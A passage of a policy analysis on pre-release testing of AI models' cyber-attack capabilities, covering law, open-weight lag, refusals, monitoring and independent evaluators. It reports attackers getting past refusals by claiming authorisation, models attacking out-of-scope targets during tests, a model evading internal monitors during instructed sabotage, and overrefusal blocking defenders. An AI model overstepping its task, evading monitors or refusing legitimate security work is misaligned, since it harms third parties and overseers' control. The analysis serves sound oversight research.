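The argument that a model is incapable of intrusion depends on low test scores. If a model scores high, the developer has to argue instead that its safeguards will stop misuse, or that the model can be trusted not to do harm. OpenAI used both arguments to justify releasing Astra. Both are harder to establish than inability, since a safeguard has to hold against every method that attackers invent, whereas no method will get an exploit out of a model that can't write one. The 14 breaches by the low-skilled attacker in the OALABS case suggest that inability may already have been a poor argument for the models of late 2025, although the breached companies may have been easy targets.

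The problem is worse for open-weight models because their users can remove the safeguards and retrain the model. The developer of a capable open-weight model therefore cannot rely on safeguards or training to argue that it is safe, but could still argue that the benefits are worth the harm or that defenders are ready for it.

### What the law requires

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them (including by adversarial testing), assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

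In the United States, the binding requirements come from states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A similar Illinois law adds annual independent audits, which begin in 2028 according to Tam's *United States*. None of these laws sets a test result above which a developer may not release a model.

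GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, defends this approach for California. AI changes so fast that regulating early may entrench bad policies, but waiting leaves people exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence and gives public bodies the power to check it. The approach is weak because some of the evidence will be reports of incidents, which pre-deployment testing is meant to prevent.

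Federal testing is voluntary. Under an order President Trump signed in June 2026, agencies are to create a framework in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. A bill introduced in November by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would make review by the National Security Agency compulsory (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). The review would last 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline. California has recommended that future legislation include safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

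### Attackers can switch to open-weight models

The OALABS report's editor believes that less restricted models such as Kimi can do what Claude did for the attacker. If so, testing and restricting closed models burdens honest customers, while criminals download a less restricted model instead.

This has some support from AISI, which in July 2026 put the best open-weight model of the time, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind closed ones. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after a few repeated attempts. Open-weight models are also cheap. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro made much less progress.

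Later that month, CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the company planned to publish the model's weights. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate from about 2% to 40%, but it shows that an open-weight model can finish the attack. Mythos Preview had been the first model of any kind to do so, only about three months earlier.

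On other measures, the gap was much wider. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 ExploitBench tasks, it never achieved the most serious outcome, running an attacker's code on the target. The best models did so in about 20. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* likewise concludes that closed models keep a clear lead in long operations, where reliability matters more than knowledge. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates for the research organisation Epoch AI that the newer GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind.

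If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a model four to seven months behind can complete tasks about 35% to 55% as long as the best model can. The gap in ability in mid-2026 was probably larger, because GLM-5.2 had matched only models from before the jump in April. AISI warns that its figures don't predict how soon open-weight models will repeat that jump.

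The usual reply is that the lag gives defenders time to prepare, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing. But Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes cheap, fast models with powerful cyber capabilities as "around the corner". Anthropic also says that securing the world's software might take years, so a few months can cover only the most urgent repairs. A compulsory review could also reduce the time available. If it held back a closed model for 60 days while open-weight developers carried on, a lag of four to seven months would give defenders only two to five months to prepare, unless they could use the model during the review.

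The objection gives good reason to doubt that restricting closed models will keep dangerous abilities away from criminals permanently, but it is a weak argument against testing, because tests are how we know the size of the lag. The case for testing before release is strongest for open-weight models, since the developer can't recall them once they are released.

### Limiting credentials may protect better

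A company doesn't need to know how capable or obedient an agent is if the agent can't reach anything valuable. Least privilege, short-lived tokens and sandboxes work against both hijacking and overreach, whichever model the agent uses, even an untested one. Security specialists were recommending such limits long before coding agents existed. Tam now advises companies to consider restricting what AI systems may do and to prepare a way to switch them off.

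This objection seems right for an organisation deciding how to protect itself from its own agents. In the experiments with planted text, two well-known products still carried out more than half of the attacks, so a company would be unwise to rely on the model's resistance. If the agent holds only a test key that gives access to nothing, a thief gains little by stealing it, however easily the agent hands it over.

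However, limits on an agent do not protect a third party whom its user has decided to attack. The victim's own limits still help, but many victims will not have them. Narrow permissions also leave some of the agent's work unfinished.

Testing can help organisations decide how much of that cost is worth paying. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC urged British organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according to Help Net Security. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote that the progress of AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". A company has more reason to remove an old, forgotten key once it knows an agent may find the key in an afternoon.

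### Stricter refusals hurt defenders

Developers often respond to a worrying test result by making the model refuse more requests. These refusals hamper defenders, as the editor of the OALABS report complained and Hugging Face's investigators found. The editor also doubts that humans can reliably tell an authorised security exercise from a real attack, so he has little hope that a model will.

Developers concede that their safeguards can hinder legitimate work. Anthropic told Axios in June that some legitimate security work would be routed away from Fable 5 at launch. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI also expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants. The monitoring can also interrupt long tasks unrelated to security. In Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but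 a task started through the API stops.

Access tiers are the main reply, because a developer can refuse strangers while helping people it has vetted. The tiers help, but vetting takes time. Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access in two days and those for Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand was delaying Red Team answers in October. A company that discovers an intruder can't wait two days, so it needs to have enrolled beforehand. Independent researchers can't get the higher tiers. Security firms need separate approval to work for clients, and Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion.

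Restricting access to the best models gives two or three companies considerable power over who may use them for defence. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. This objection concerns what developers do with test results, rather than testing itself. Better tests of wrongful refusal would help defenders by showing which restrictions block legitimate work without stopping many attackers.

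### When test results and field evidence disagree

Many people, including the testers, doubt that tests predict what happens outside the laboratory. For example, the simulated networks lack human defenders, and the models run without their usual safeguards. Such differences make real attacks harder in some ways and easier in others.

The evidence on refusals conflicts more sharply. Recent models refused 84% to 91% of malicious requests in Anthropic's Claude Code test, but the OALABS logs contained ten policy blocks in more than 1,000 sessions. There are three possible explanations.

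OALABS Research acknowledges that the older models may have been more willing to comply. OpenAI's jailbreak results suggest that one generation can make a large difference, since compliance fell from 41% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% with Astra. However, OpenAI measured this on its own set of jailbreaks. In June, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is newer than the attacker's Opus 4.5, initially refused but then complied when the ransomware operator Gambit described opened a new session and claimed to have permission.

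The difference in safeguards explains little, because it should have pushed the figures the other way. Anthropic ran its test without classifiers, whereas the attacker used the public service with whatever protections it then had, which may have been light. Guru and colleagues describe real-time blocking of prohibited requests as a feature of Anthropic's most capable models.

The design of the test probably explains most of the gap. Anthropic's 61 malicious prompts were requests that its policy forbids. The attacker presented everything as an authorised exercise, and his requests were mostly for reconnaissance, exploits and data from a named target, all of which a penetration tester might want. If the models refused 90% of openly malicious requests, ten blocks would mean he made only about 11 of them. Even at a refusal rate of 50%, he would have made only about 20. He breached 14 companies,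 so he surely made more harmful requests than that, and the models must have taken nearly all of them for legitimate work. The two results are therefore compatible, because the test measured refusals of openly malicious requests, which the attacker seldom made.

Someone with the logs could check this by replaying the attacker's requests, in order and with his pretext, against simulated targets. Running them on the old models and on current ones, each with and without classifiers, would show how much each explanation contributes. Developers could then add recorded attacks like this one to their tests, which would make later results a better guide to real attackers.

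### Developers grade their own models

A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to find it safe, which Goemans and colleagues count among the ways a safety case can fail. A developer can also have a reason to find its model dangerous. The newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* suggests that Anthropic's restricted release had elements of a publicity stunt, since a company whose model is ahead loses little by calling it too dangerous to sell. A reader who distrusts developers therefore can't be sure which way their results are biased.

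Independent testing has supported the developers' claims about capability. AISI found both Mythos Preview and Astra far ahead of earlier models. The results on behaviour are less reassuring. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the benchmark its agents had been working on, and left tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In a separate simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's coding tasks, Astra's behaviour was flagged as seriously misaligned about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol's.

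AISI's supply-chain study compared the same two models and found the opposite, with Astra completing out-of-scope attacks far more often. OpenAI counted attempts on one kind of target and AISI counted completed attacks on another, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. But anyone who had seen only OpenAI's test would have expected Astra to stay within its task. OpenAI modelled its test on an incident it already knew about, and developers may be good at training models not to repeat known failures without preventing new ones.

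That is a strong argument for outside evaluators, provided they can choose their own tests. But Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes the rules California has passed to keep AI auditors independent. Auditors may not assess their own earlier work or take a job where a financial interest would be expected to impair their judgement. However, the state doesn't require developers to hire an auditor. Compulsory registration of auditors was originally due to begin in 2029, but the governor has ordered parts of the scheme to start about a year sooner.

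### Testing is itself dangerous

A critic could fairly argue that testers create the danger they claim to measure. Tests have already led to attacks on outsiders, and the people in charge were sometimes slow to notice. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not learn of the Hugging Face attack until a week after it happened.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) accepts that building and testing capable models inside the company carries its own risks. Testing less would remove only some of these risks, because developers train agents by letting them attempt difficult tasks with real tools, and a model can overreach during that training, before any evaluator sees it. Without the tests, customers, including some criminals, would also be the first to discover what the model can do.

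The practical response is to run the tests in stricter conditions, as AISI did when it kept Zero Energy offline, although this loses some realism. The need for containment also conflicts with the demand for outside evaluators, because every additional organisation that receives a model with its safeguards off is another place where containment can fail or a thief can steal a key. Several of the known incidents took place in environments run by one outside company. Fewer evaluators with better isolation may be safer than many with ordinary office security, even if that means fewer independent opinions.

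### Alternatives and complements

| Measure | What it is good at | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Staged access | Keeping strangers away from the strongest abilities while defenders use them | Stolen accounts, defenders who haven't enrolled, open-weight models |
| Monitoring after release | Attacks spread over many requests, new methods, overreach during real work | It usually needs an attack to have begun, and can't cover models run privately |
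| Outside evaluators | Blind spots and bias in the developer's own tests | Limited access and staff, and more places where containment can fail |
| Narrower permissions | Hijacking and overreach, whatever the model | Organisations that don't adopt them, and work that needs broad access |

Staged access depends on testing, because a developer has to know which models to restrict. Staged access also produces evidence of what a model can do on real systems, because vetted users try it before everyone else has it.

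Monitoring after release can correct errors in earlier tests. OpenAI now monitors all use of Astra in which the model operates tools, which takes considerable computing power, and Anthropic requires most members of its verification programme to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse. Monitoring has limits even on the developer's own service. When OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out certain acts of sabotage, the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. Nothing similar has been found in ordinary use, but a monitor that reads a model's reasoning becomes less reliable as the model gets better at controlling what it writes in that reasoning.

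The best combination of safeguards differs between closed and open-weight models. If the developer of a closed model underestimates the danger, it can tighten access, add a classifier or ban the attacker after release, so the misuse may last only weeks. Open-weight models don't allow these corrections, which leaves only testing before release and stronger defences at the potential victims. Yet closed models have so far had the most thorough tests, the tightest access rules and the closest monitoring.
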